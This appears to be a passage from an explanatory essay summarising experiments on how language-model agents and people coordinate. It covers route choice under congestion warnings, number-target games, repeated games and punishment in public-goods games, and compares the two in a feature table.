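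In one condition, a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, and groups of 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64 minutes of travel. In another, the message added that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, which might become congested. About 96 per cent of the agents then took the other road and averaged 95 minutes. This pattern lasted for all 100 rounds, although with 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its travel time from 95 minutes to 26.

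This resembles holding out more than a stag hunt, because any one agent would gain by moving alone. The agents often said they stayed because they expected others to switch or crowd a road. Few of the others switched, apparently because they expected the same.

People handled the warning much better than agents did. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received the warning or just the previous day's travel times. Agents in groups of the same size averaged 96 minutes with the warning and 73 with just the travel times. Some people nearly always took the recommended road, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept to their habit throughout the session. Among the agents that received the warning, 98 of 100 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

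Another 24 groups mixed people and agents, and all of them received the warning.

| Agents among 20 players | People who took the recommended road | People's average time | Agents' average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 91% | 44 min | 80 min |

People moved to the road the agents had left less crowded, which helped the whole group, and people most of all. They did so without knowing how many of the players were AI. Their average guess was between 63 and 69 per cent, whether the true figure was 25 or 75 per cent. They may simply have learned which road was faster.

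People's expectations of a machine partner can still affect their choices. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a game won by whoever picks the number closest to a fraction of the average. Players chose zero, the equilibrium choice, more often against language models than against other people. Some explained that they expected the models to reason well and even to cooperate.

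The result on the roads depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but their average times rose by only 3 to 5 minutes. GPT-5.4 mini no longer got stuck when it could reason before answering, although the warning still slowed it down. The newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, even when the message contained no warning. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ezaki and colleagues ran the human and all-agent groups at different times and with different incentives, so the gap between 62 and 96 minutes doesn't precisely measure the difference between people and models.

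*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) reports a related difference in a game where everyone wants the same thing. Each player in a group of 2 to 17 submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. They have 15 rounds and can't talk to each other.

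If ten players learn that their total is 20 too low and each adds 20, they overshoot by 180. They need to make smaller changes, or let one player adjust while the others keep their numbers. In the larger human groups, 19 per cent of players kept the same number for a whole game when the feedback gave the size of the error. No group of language models had such a player. When told the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of it on average, while the models corrected about 139 per cent.

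People also improved from game to game, while the models mostly did not. But in groups of two or three that were told only "too high" or "too low", the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, needed fewer rounds than people, averaging 6.7 to their 9.3. Maini and colleagues took the human results from a 2011 experiment and tested models from 2024 and 2025.

An older experiment suggests that a model may predict its partner's moves and still fail to adjust to them. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do to be fair. GPT-4 could predict the pattern after a few rounds but kept choosing its own preferred option. When it had to predict the partner's move before each choice, it coordinated more successfully, including with human players.

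### Comparing people and agents feature by feature

No experiment varies all the differences between people and learned agents at once, so the table marks which comparisons have been tested and which are inferred.

| Feature | People | Learned agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of talk | One exchange is often enough in a stag hunt | One word was enough in a stag hunt, but the dining philosophers needed several rounds | Tested, in separate experiments |
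| Similarity | Habits differ and tend to last | Copies of a model often choose alike | Tested in the same game |
| Liability for broken promises | Courts, employers and reputation | Punishment inside a game, or none | Punishment tested; legal liability inferred |
| Power to change the rules | Can add a vote, a deadline or a contract | Usually work within a protocol that a designer chose | Mostly inferred |
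| Speed | Hours or weeks for a committee | Seconds for a message, longer for the work | Inferred |

The evidence that punishment makes agents cooperate is hard to separate from the effect of letting them talk. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which groups of five language-model agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of cases when they had no manager and could not talk, and in every case under a manager who could punish them. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and in another experiment messages alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Qwen Plus agents also contributed more under a manager, but kept breaking promises. Unlike a stag hunt, this game rewards free-riding, so players in a stag hunt may need less enforcement.

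A person who breaks a contract can lose money or a job. A language-model agent usually owns nothing, so a penalty has to fall on its operator, and the agent's behaviour changes only if the operator retrains or reconfigures it. Within a single task, a deposit could still protect the agent's partner if it is paid to the partner automatically when the agent breaks the agreement.

People can also change a game that isn't working. Seyedin and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people voluntarily moved into groups that could punish free-riders. The agents in Seyedin and colleagues' own study could elect a manager every five rounds, but groups of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Electing a manager also gives agents much less power than rewriting the rules would. Coding agents with the right permissions could create a lock file or agree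 on a lead agent, but they might not think to do so during a stall.

Faster negotiation probably helps only a little. In the committee example, suppose the agents exchange offers so quickly that each round reduces the payoff by 1 per cent instead of 10. They now lose less by insisting, so they do it more often, and the average negotiation grows from 4.5 rounds to about 34. Each agent's expected payoff barely rises, from 5.9 to 6.0. A coin toss would still give each of them 8 on average, in a single round.
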